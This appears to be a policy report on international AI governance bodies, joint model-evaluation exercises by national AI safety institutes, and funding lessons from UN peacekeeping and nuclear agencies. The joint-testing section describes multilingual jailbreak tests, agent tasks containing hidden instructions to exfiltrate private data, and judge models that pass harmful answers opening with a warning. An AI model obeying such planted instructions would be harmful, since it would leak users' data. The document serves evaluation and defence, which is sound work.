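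Several governments have joined or backed more than one initiative. Kenya belongs to the Network, signed in Shanghai, and had a leader among those who called for control of frontier models in September. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed in Shanghai and also supported the September call. Guey and colleagues considered three roles for the new organisation: a rival to Western bodies, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take elsewhere. They thought the evidence best fitted the last of these, and the overlapping signatures support that view. A government with few AI specialists has good reason to join several bodies, but it may end up promising the same few specialists to all of them.

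### The Call for Control

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with the support of 22 political leaders. As Hindustan Times reported, these leaders included the prime ministers of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Spain, Germany's chancellor, South Africa's president and the president of the European Commission. Leaders from the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed. The signatories include both close American allies and states that had signed China's agreement two months earlier.

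At least five of the Network's ten members had a leader on the list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not. These are the four states whose absence matters most, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers, Britain has the best-known national testing institute, and France is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's few developers of large models. The signatories could set up a respectable institution without them, but it would have very little to inspect.

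The leaders also asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation capabilities, but no signatory offered resources for this. It would be unfair to read much into that, because a joint statement is a normal way to start a negotiation and this one remains open to further signatures. But the statement leaves the hardest question, who would provide the evaluators, to a later meeting.

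Coverage of the launch did not explain why the four governments were absent. Britain and France probably weren't hostile to the aims, since both soon proposed similar international schemes of their own. They may have preferred to lead rather than sign somebody else's text, but that is a guess based on their later proposals.

### The Paris appeal

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened governments and technology companies remotely to support a common text on AI security. It calls for independent assessments, better incident reporting and clearer responsibilities. Its signatories include companies, unlike those of the September call. According to Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site that summarised the French presidency's announcement, the developers committed to sharing information about known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should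 cover malicious use and loss of human control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

Seven companies took part, and Libnanews names four of them: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also build large models, so at least three of these six stayed out. No company's reason for staying out is on record, and not signing in November doesn't necessarily mean a company opposes outside testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, has his own plan for a testing body.

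Three of the four named companies are American. They endorsed an international text while their own government was resisting international regulation, so a company's position can differ from its government's. But they committed to little. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so a company could wait two years before publishing anything and still comply. It could also classify an embarrassing result as sensitive, unless somebody else has the right to decide what counts as sensitive. The companies mostly promised information about their models, which is much less than access to the models themselves.

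The governments at the meeting wanted different things. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on how to assess risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. That position fits easily with membership of the Network but would fit badly with an inspectorate that applied one rule to everybody. Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the Paris text and welcomed the presence of company heads, whom the September call he launched had addressed from outside.

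Britain came closest to offering a resource. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using AISI's expertise and said he would put AI at the front of discussions when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the leaders of the G20, the group of large rich and developing economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in the city on 27–28 November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes four parts. People would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks. The public would share in the benefits, for instance in medicine.

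Burnham again offered AISI's help in evaluating companies' models. The institute was also due to publish proposed international technical standards before the December 2026 G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the chair from the United States. Both are real contributions that Britain can make without anyone else's agreement, but AISI can't test a model unless its developer supplies it.

A cyberattack in the week before the hearing seems to have helped bring the plan forward. It forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham read out a letter he had requested from AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that there was "no reliable evidence"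 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The attack made AI security urgent for the British government, but it did not harm the US or Chinese governments.

Politico interviewed officials, politicians and industry leaders about the plan, and the Greek news site Enikos published a detailed account of its reporting. One person familiar with the British discussions described the approach as "almost" a coalition of the willing. Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Some in the British government see a two-stage process in which countries would first agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. They would then negotiate a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

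A coalition of the willing can start without reluctant states, but G20 leaders decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a compact or insist on weaker wording. Politico draws a parallel with Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used it to win support for stricter financial rules after the 2008 crash. Brown had the advantage of a crisis that had already hit all the major economies.

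As of December 2026 the compact had no text and no signatories, and critics in Britain think the plan is unready. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles needed a lot of work. An MP from Burnham's own party called the approach a mess and claimed that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, but officials expected no separate session on technology in Miami, and a former British negotiator expected detailed talks only in 2027.

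Burnham spoke to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei's principles for AI legislation, set out in a November essay, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, so at least one large developer may be willing to accept outside testing as a legal duty. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis has signed up to the compact, which has no text to sign.

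### What Washington and Beijing object to

The United States objects mainly to international authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. The government acted on this view in February 2026 by voting against the appointment of members to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel has no regulatory power.

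The United States has stayed in bodies that leave it in charge at home, including GPAI and the Network, where its own institute does its own testing. It can therefore object to global regulation and still share a good deal of technical work, provided that the work isn't called governance and no outsider can give orders to an American company. These conditions make the first stage of the British plan easier to imagine than the second. They also limit what Washington would probably accept from an institution like the one the 22 leaders want, which would verify commitments and bring governments together when models passed a set level of capability.

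China's stated position is nearly the opposite. Guey and colleagues note that Chinese statements present the UN as the main venue for global rules. China's 2023 declaration on AI governance also put AI development under a UN framework, and supporting the UN is one of the three priorities of the Shanghai organisation. Beijing stresses national sovereignty and the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, a view on which a small group of rich states should not write the rules for everyone.

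This preference explains why China has kept away from Western groups, but not why it was absent from the September call. The 22 leaders proposed an institution under the UN, and Guterres welcomed the idea, so concern about the venue alone would not have stopped China from signing. China more likely objected to the institution's power to verify what developers do. Wilkinson and colleagues judged that China could not accept verification that exposed its companies' model weights and training methods. The Shanghai organisation does not ask for such verification. This explanation is an inference from China's interests, as China has published no explanation that would settle the matter.

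Both governments have joined or founded shared bodies, but neither has agreed to let one examine its companies' unreleased models. One cites concerns about who makes the rules and the other cites sovereignty and fairness, though the result is much the same for an evaluator who wants to test the most capable models.

### How individual experts are chosen

Experts can sometimes take part when their governments won't. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments. Under the panel's founding resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call, selects candidates, and recommends them to the General Assembly, which appoints them. He must seek expertise across several disciplines and regional and gender balance, and give due consideration to nominations from member states. UN employees are not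 eligible, and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel, so about one in 65 succeeded. Plenty of scientists are evidently willing to do this work when it is prestigious and part-time. The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. That rule stops any country or company from dominating the panel, and it meant that two Americans took seats despite their government's vote. But the United States and China have most of the people who have built frontier models, and together they can fill only four of the 40 seats. This limit is less of a problem for a panel that reviews published evidence than for a team that has to run difficult tests.

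The members' independence has limits. Governments can nominate candidates and have the final vote on the list. A state that objected to one candidate would have to oppose all 40 or persuade the Secretary-General beforehand to drop that person, and such lobbying would leave little trace. Disclosure helps outsiders spot a member who owns shares in an AI company, but it doesn't remove the financial interest.

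The International AI Safety Report regularly reviews the evidence on risks from advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Around 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate representatives to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the text says. Governments can therefore object to the findings but not veto them. No assembly votes on the contributors, so a great deal depends on Bengio's judgement in choosing writers. The British government also supplies much of the organisational support through its AISI, which provides the secretariat.

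A General Assembly vote gives the UN panel more standing with governments than a chair's personal selection could, while the Safety Report's writers are freer to choose colleagues for their knowledge of a narrow subject. Neither arrangement gives its experts the right to examine unreleased models.

The table sets the main bodies and statements against the three levels of commitment, as of early December 2026.

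| Body or statement | Who has signed | Who has joined | What resources anyone has supplied or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai organisation | 37 states | China has ratified and Russia's government has accepted the agreement | China provides the headquarters city; members will owe yearly dues |
| Call for Control | 22 political leaders | Nothing to join yet | None |
| Paris appeal | Governments and seven companies | Nothing to join | Britain offered AISI's expertise; companies promised information about risks, with no date |
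| Manchester Compact | Nobody; no text yet | Nothing to join | Britain offered AISI's expertise and draft technical standards |
| The Network | Signatories of the Seoul Statement of 2024 | Nine countries and the European Union | Members use their own institutes' staff; three pledged research money at the launch |
| GPAI | States that adhere to the OECD's AI principles | 46 countries and the European Union | New members pay €20,000 a year and must be able to nominate experts |
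| UN scientific panel | 117 states voted to appoint the members | 40 individuals | Members' time and expertise |
| International AI Safety Report | No signature required | About 100 experts, plus advisers whom governments nominate | Contributors' expertise; AISI provides the secretariat |

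## How have countries divided the work in joint AI tests?

The Network's members have published three joint tests of AI models, and the reports show who did which part of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies the roles of all ten members based on these reports. The table summarizes its findings. A dash means that the published record lists no role for a member, though the member may still have contributed.

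| Member | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led; ran tests | Co-led the language tests and ran all of them | Led and ran the leakage and fraud tests |
| United Kingdom | Co-led; ran tests | Led and ran the cybersecurity tests | Led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with others |
| United States | Co-led; ran tests | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |
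| Japan | – | Co-led the language tests; translated; reran the Japanese tests | Translated and rated Japanese |
| Australia | – | Reran the Mandarin tests | Ran cybersecurity tests; translated and rated |
| France | – | Supplied a cybersecurity test set; rated French | Supplied tasks; ran variations; rated French |
| South Korea | – | Translated cybersecurity tests; rated Korean | Ran variations; rated Korean |
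| European Union | – | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | – | Translated and rated Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and rated Farsi |
| Kenya | – | Rated Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and rated Kiswahili |

### Three institutes and one model

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B. They met weekly in October and November 2024 and used three public sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU tests performance in fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the first two sets were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model, but the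 members mainly wanted to see whether separate teams would get the same results.

At first, countries did not divide the work. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The scores still differed, at 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean.

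The teams swapped code and output logs and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a problem never gives its answer. The other was parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A parser can mark a correct answer wrong if it expects a different format. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An institute working alone might have published the earlier 89.9% without realizing that its test settings had lowered Llama's score.

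The teams deliberately used different methods on SQuAD2.0. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, with the British providing no examples and the Singaporeans four. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The scores, which combine precision and recall, were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, while the British score is closer to its performance in ordinary use. The members concluded that evaluators should document such choices and report a range of scores.

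On MMMLU, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the American team had supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which could have caused some of the gap. In the discussion afterwards, members suggested working with native speakers, and they built the second exercise around that idea.

### Safety in ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large from France's Mistral AI and Gemma 2 from Google. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

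The 699 English prompts came from existing collections. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, wrote 400 on privacy, intellectual property and crime. Another 48 came from a Japanese collection on private and sensitive information, and 251 from a Meta collection of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore then ran both models in every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and sent the answers to the other institutes with a guide for rating them.

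Raters judged an answer acceptable if it was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the gap was widest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaks. But on privacy, both models did better in at least one other language than in English. Most languages had few raters and each was tested in a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

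The exercise's finding about automated grading is more useful now than its scores. Evaluators often use a second model as a judge because people are too slow to read thousands of answers. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human raters in more than 5% of cases, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement occurred when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning.

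A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem. On the MLCommons prompts, the Japanese raters found 111 of the two models' 800 answers unacceptable. The judge passed 59 of those 111, so it missed more than half of the unacceptable answers, though the misses were only about 7% of all answers. The Japanese raters could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. If that influenced them, it probably made the judge look more reliable than it was.

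The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members divided the work in a joint test. Britain led the cybersecurity part, which used Mistral Large. Britain ran 40 public hacking tasks ten times each in English and Korean (800 runs), and 13,000 prompts from a test set France had built for its own use, also ten times each (130,000 runs). Japan and South Korea translated the tests, and several members read the logs. This time the members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software. They found that these steps saved time reconciling results.

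### Agents, and an American absence

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

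Singapore's part had 79 fraud tasks and 79 leakage tasks in nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were not included. The tools were simulated, so no money moved when an agent agreed to send stolen funds. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent requests with a trap. For example, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send out private data, or post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent that refused the whole job also failed these tasks, because a useful assistant should do the harmless part.

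One of the two agents ran on a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private. The first two exercises had used only models that anyone could download.

The members again compared human raters with judge models, this time using two judges. Adan and colleagues report that the rate of disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge. It was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. The second exercise used different tasks, so its rates aren't strictly comparable with these, but a judge can make more errors when it must assess everything an agent did as well as its final answer.

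Britain, Australia and the European Union ran tests in the cybersecurity part, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran tests.

The other nine members of the Network carried out the third exercise without the United States, which had co-led the first. The United States had not left the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those represented at the directors' meeting that July, when the Network released the results.

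### What only local participants could add

Local raters caught errors that Singapore would have had trouble finding from its own data. Kenyan raters found an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), which the judge had not recorded as a refusal. Canada's Farsi rater noticed that the judge rarely recognised a refusal unless it came in the first words. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, so models often explained first and declined later. The judge also passed an answer in which a model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended, in Farsi, sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers.

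Local knowledge also helped identify questions that made no sense outside the country they came from. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer there was harmless. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote its own tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which a translator working from an English list would not have produced. These made up ten of the 79 fraud tasks.

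The Network can test AI in a language without including a country where it is widely spoken. Canada handled Cantonese and Farsi, and the Network tested Telugu and Hindi without India. An institute in London could hire Kiswahili speakers, but it would find it harder to recruit people who know which scams are common in Nairobi this year and how Kenyan law treats them. A national institute's distinctive contribution is therefore probably its knowledge of local risks and rules more than its language skills.

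Members duplicated some of the work, mostly for good reason. Repeating the GSM8K tests exposed the faulty settings. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The members divided the languages among themselves, which avoided most of the waste of translating the same prompts twice.

### Who could repeat the tests

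Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and controlling it. The leading institutes also ran the models in every exercise. Kenya went from rating answers to writing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own software and scored them with its own instruments. No record shows that Kenya could have rerun them. Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration", in which a participant supplies labour or data while others control the design and the equipment.

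That label seems harsher than the record supports. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of both reports, and Adan and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the documents whether Kenya chose its role. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model. It may simply have been efficient for one institute to run everything and send out the answers.

They also point out that the judges in the third exercise did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over the tests. The second exercise doesn't fit that pattern. Although Japan co-led the work, disagreement was highest in Japanese, and it was 5% or less in Kiswahili. Models had less Kiswahili and Telugu text to learn from, which could explain the third exercise's result regardless of who controlled the software.

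Adan and colleagues sensibly recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. An institute that only receives answers can't check the settings, and the first exercise showed how much settings matter. Direct access should be cheap when the model is free to download and small enough to run on modest hardware, but giving ten institutes a part each to lead would require many more meetings.

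### How the members paid for coordination

The members seem to have contributed mainly in kind, with each paying its own staff and the leaders also paying for most of the computing. None appears to have published what an exercise cost.

In the second exercise, a language with the full set of prompts had 1,398 answers to rate, 699 from each of the two models. If a rater spent two minutes on each answer, the rating would take about 47 hours, not counting translation or discussion. A small institute can do that once or twice a year but would struggle to do it for every new model.

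The list of contributors grew from 46 names in the second exercise to 70 in the third. Kenya had the same four contributors both times, and in the third exercise they wrote tasks as well as translating and rating. Australia could call on more people because it sought help outside government. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names five organisations whose researchers helped, including a university institute and a security company, but doesn't mention whether they were paid.

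Singapore also contributed its testing tool Moonshot, and Britain contributed Inspect. Each tool was already useful to its own country's institute, and sharing it cost little extra. But as in Olson's "privileged" groups, where one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone, the providers meet their own needs first and the other members adapt.

### From open models to unreleased ones

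These tests show that institutes from several countries can agree on a method, find each other's mistakes and divide up a large task. They provide very little evidence about whether the same institutes could cooperate on an unreleased model, because most of the models tested were free to download, and the closed one in the third exercise may already have been on sale to the public.

The most productive parts of the exercises would be the hardest to repeat with an unreleased model. Three teams found the GSM8K errors because all three could run Llama and share complete logs. The developer of an unreleased model might give access to one trusted institute and refuse the other nine. The language tests depended on sending thousands of answers abroad, so even if the developer agreed to wider access, somebody would have to decide which logs were too sensitive for raters in other countries to read.

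The stakes were also low. The Network stated that the second exercise did not indicate whether a model was safe or fit for release, and it did not disclose in its report which model had done better. If a joint finding could delay a product, companies and governments would have a much stronger reason to argue over the test settings.

### The 2026 guidance and a smaller joint test

The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable questions, make results comparable, draw out a model's best relevant performance, keep logs and find bugs. These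 are largely the problems the three teams had with Llama in 2024.

The members also divided the writing. Singapore published a companion piece on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. Canada argued for as much openness as possible about methods, except where details of biological, chemical or cyber tests could help an attacker. France advised evaluators short of time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light test before paying for a deeper one. Publishing guidance is cheaper than joint testing and can reach evaluators who will never join the Network. But the guidance is only advice, and following it does not give an evaluator access to the model it needs to test.

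Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026, but Singapore and South Korea ran one together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) followed up a problem that members had noticed in the third exercise, that agents can mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them. The two institutes wrote 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Each then built its own versions of the software and simulated users, to see whether the findings depended on who had built the test. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

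They also changed the scoring in a way that addresses the earlier trouble with judges. For each task, they gave the judge 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a password-like access key, instead of asking whether an answer was acceptable. If an agent never got as far as sending the email, that question didn't count towards its safety score. The institutes tracked those cases separately so that an incompetent agent would not look like a careful one. South Korea had only translated and rated in the second exercise, but sixteen months later it was designing a test and running its own half.

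## Who sends staff, who pays and who supplies the logistics?

After states sign an agreement, someone has to staff the body, house it and pay its bills. States can contribute in five main ways, and each gives the contributor a different kind of control.

| Method | What the contributor controls | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | A vote on the total budget, but not the use of its own money | It breaks an obligation, and may lose its vote |
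| Voluntary contribution | The amount, the timing and usually the purpose | It breaks no rule, and the project it funded shrinks or closes |
| Secondment | Who goes, for how long, and what job they return to | The post falls vacant and the person's knowledge goes home |
| In-kind supply | Which equipment, data or model access to provide, and on what terms | The body must buy a substitute, if anyone sells one |
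| Hosting | The premises, entry visas and often the local staff | The body must move or suspend its work |

### UN peacekeeping: who pays and who serves

Peacekeeping is the best-known example of some states paying while others send people. Every UN member owes a share of the cost. The poorest states get a 90% discount on their ordinary UN rate, and the five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge to cover the discounts. For the first half of 2026, the United Nations (2026) charged its members $38.1 million for the small force that observes the ceasefire between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights. The United States owed about $10 million of this and Rwanda owed $114.

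Rwanda also had more soldiers and police in UN peacekeeping than any other country. The table combines the 2026 payment shares with the personnel counts in the United Nations' *Uniformed Personnel Contributing Countries by Ranking* (2026).

| State | Share of peacekeeping costs | Uniformed personnel, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1% | Outside the top 15 |
| China | 23.8% | 1,661 (8th) |
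| Japan | 6.9% | Outside the top 15 |
| Germany | 5.7% | Outside the top 15 |
| United Kingdom | 4.7% | Outside the top 15 |
| France | 4.6% | Outside the top 15 |
| Italy | 2.8% | 901 (14th) |
| India | 0.2% | 4,278 (3rd) |
| Pakistan | 0.02% | 2,413 (5th) |
| Nepal | 0.001% | 4,340 (2nd) |
| Bangladesh | 0.001% | 4,148 (4th) |
| Rwanda | 0.0003% | 4,405 (1st) |

The five countries that send the most people together supply nearly 20,000 and owe about 0.25% of the bill. Of the 15 countries that send the most, only China and Italy each pay more than 1%.

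The UN pays governments for the contingents they send. Since July 2022 the rate has been $1,448 per person per month, whichever country the person comes from, so a government receives about $13.9 million a year for a battalion of 800. UN officials surveyed ten contributing countries and found an average cost of $1,474.68, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript of the General Assembly's budget committee. The survey included allowances, kit, medical checks, transport within the country and UN training, but not ordinary military pay, which a government owes its soldiers wherever they serve. On average, the payment therefore nearly covers the extra cost of sending someone abroad, and a country with low costs may receive more than it spends on those extras. The committee agreed an updated rate in June 2026.

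Much of the equipment also comes from the countries that send troops. Missions share the cost of a logistics base and, in Africa, a service centre in Entebbe, Uganda. The UN reimburses countries separately for the equipment they supply, and only for items that pass quarterly inspections showing they work, according to *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, in the newsletter casquebleu. An AI body that accepted computing power in kind would need similar inspections, since some of the pledged chips might be out of service.

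### When the largest payer stops paying

The system's weakness is that two states owe half the money. The United States was already $1.5 billion behind on its peacekeeping payments when the financial year began in July 2025, according to Arab News' *UN to slash a quarter of peacekeepers globally over lack of funds*. In August President Trump cancelled about $800 million that Congress had approved for peacekeeping.

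When members pay late, the UN can draw on a reserve fund, move cash between missions, or delay reimbursing the countries that contribute troops. These measures depend on the money arriving eventually. In October 2025 the UN expected the United States to leave more than half of its bill for the year unpaid, so the Secretary-General ordered missions to cut spending by 15%.

Most of that cut fell on troops and police. Civilian salaries make up about 26% of mission budgets and are hard to reduce mid-year. Running costs make up another 28%, and a mission can't operate without fuel. The remaining 46% pays for troops, police and their equipment, and the Secretary-General can reduce troop and police numbers without asking the Security Council. casquebleu reports that the plan was to send home about a quarter of the troops and police. If costs fell in proportion, that would account for about 11.5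 of the 15 percentage points cut.

By 30 April 2026 the United States owed $2.25 billion for peacekeeping and China owed $870 million, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The UN had paid what it owed for troops but still owed governments $483 million for equipment in active missions, so some fairly poor countries were in effect lending it money because the United States and China had not paid.

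Under the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' worth of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly decides that it could not help falling behind. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget, which removed the immediate threat to its vote in 2027, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). It paid only $102 million towards peacekeeping. A month later, unpaid peacekeeping dues stood at $4.1 billion and two states owed about 88% of that, according to an Indian delegate cited in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The penalty may well have prompted the September payment, but it gives a large debtor a reason to pay just enough to keep its vote.

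A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even when it had underspent because they hadn't paid. Those credits lowered the next year's dues, so the UN began that year with even less cash. In June 2026 members agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has actually received. The UN's financial controller then expected to return about $320 million over the following year instead of $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. Founders of an AI body could avoid this problem by stating in its first financial regulations that it will return only money it has received.

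Members also approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for 2026–27, 10% lower than the year before, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. casquebleu had warned against lowering the budget to match reduced spending. If the largest payer then withholds part of the smaller budget too, missions have to cut again. An American delegate called the new budget a restructuring, and some of the savings do come from streamlining, for example in Kosovo, so it is too early to say that this spiral of cuts has begun.

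### The nuclear agency and the test-ban stations

The IAEA also charges its members assessed contributions, and the United States owes roughly a quarter of them. Governments give voluntary money on top of this regular budget, much of it for purposes they choose. Some lend "cost-free experts", specialists who work at the agency at their own governments' expense. About twenty states run support programmes that develop inspection equipment, train inspectors or analyse samples in national laboratories.

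This gives the agency skills and laboratories it could not afford alone. It also gives countries with advanced nuclear industries a large say in which inspection tools get built. A donor can end a gift or a loan of staff without breaking any rule, but a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote, much as it would at the UN.

The IAEA also temporarily lost its largest funder over a dispute unrelated to the quality of its inspections. In September 1982 the United States walked out and withheld its funding after the agency's general conference rejected Israel's credentials. It returned the following year, after the agency had confirmed that Israel could take part.

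The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead divides the work between host states and an organisation in Vienna. It provides for 321 stations around the world that detect the shock waves, sounds or radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion, and 16 laboratories that support them. Each host state owns and operates the stations on its territory, usually through a national institute. The Vienna organisation collects dues from members, pays the running costs of most stations and distributes the data. For 120 auxiliary earthquake-monitoring stations, the host state pays most of the running costs.

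A member that falls more than a year behind on its dues loses its vote in the Vienna organisation. The more serious risk is that a host will switch off its station. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test site, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally defensible because the treaty has never entered into force.

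The network can tolerate some of this because other countries' stations can often detect the same event. A similar design might suit some kinds of AI monitoring, such as incident reporting, where a victim in one country can report what a developer in another has not. It would work badly for testing unreleased models, because if the only company that holds a model refuses access, evaluators cannot get it elsewhere.

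### What the AI bodies have to spend

AI bodies depend mainly on national budgets, which vary widely. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Britain's initial funding was £100 million over two years, about nine times as much per year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but many of them write guidance and enforce the AI Act instead of testing models. Singapore built its institute on a university research centre that had opened two years earlier with S$50 million. Japan placed its institute inside an existing government technology agency, with several ministries taking part.

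These are launch figures, and they don't all include the same costs. An institute inside a larger agency may use that agency's offices, lawyers and computers without those costs appearing in its own budget. The figures still show that small donations from poorer members could not fund a shared body. Canada's whole annual allocation would pay for only a small testing team and its computing.

The Network has no large common budget, and the International AI Safety Report depends on Britain for its secretariat. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) identified three plausible hosts that could take over the report. The network of institutes faced an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had less political baggage but weaker funding. They also thought Britain might need to continue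 until an alternative was ready, and more than two years later it was still providing the secretariat. A host with money tends to bring political interests too.

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the UN's scientific panel within existing resources. This spared member states a new bill, but the panel's support staff must compete for money in an organisation that has been short of cash since before the panel began work.

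Governments and companies have also pooled money for research. AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for work on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Canada's institute, charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, which also offered computing power. Researchers apply for grants, so backers have less control over the results than if they commissioned the work themselves, but they still influence which questions get funded.

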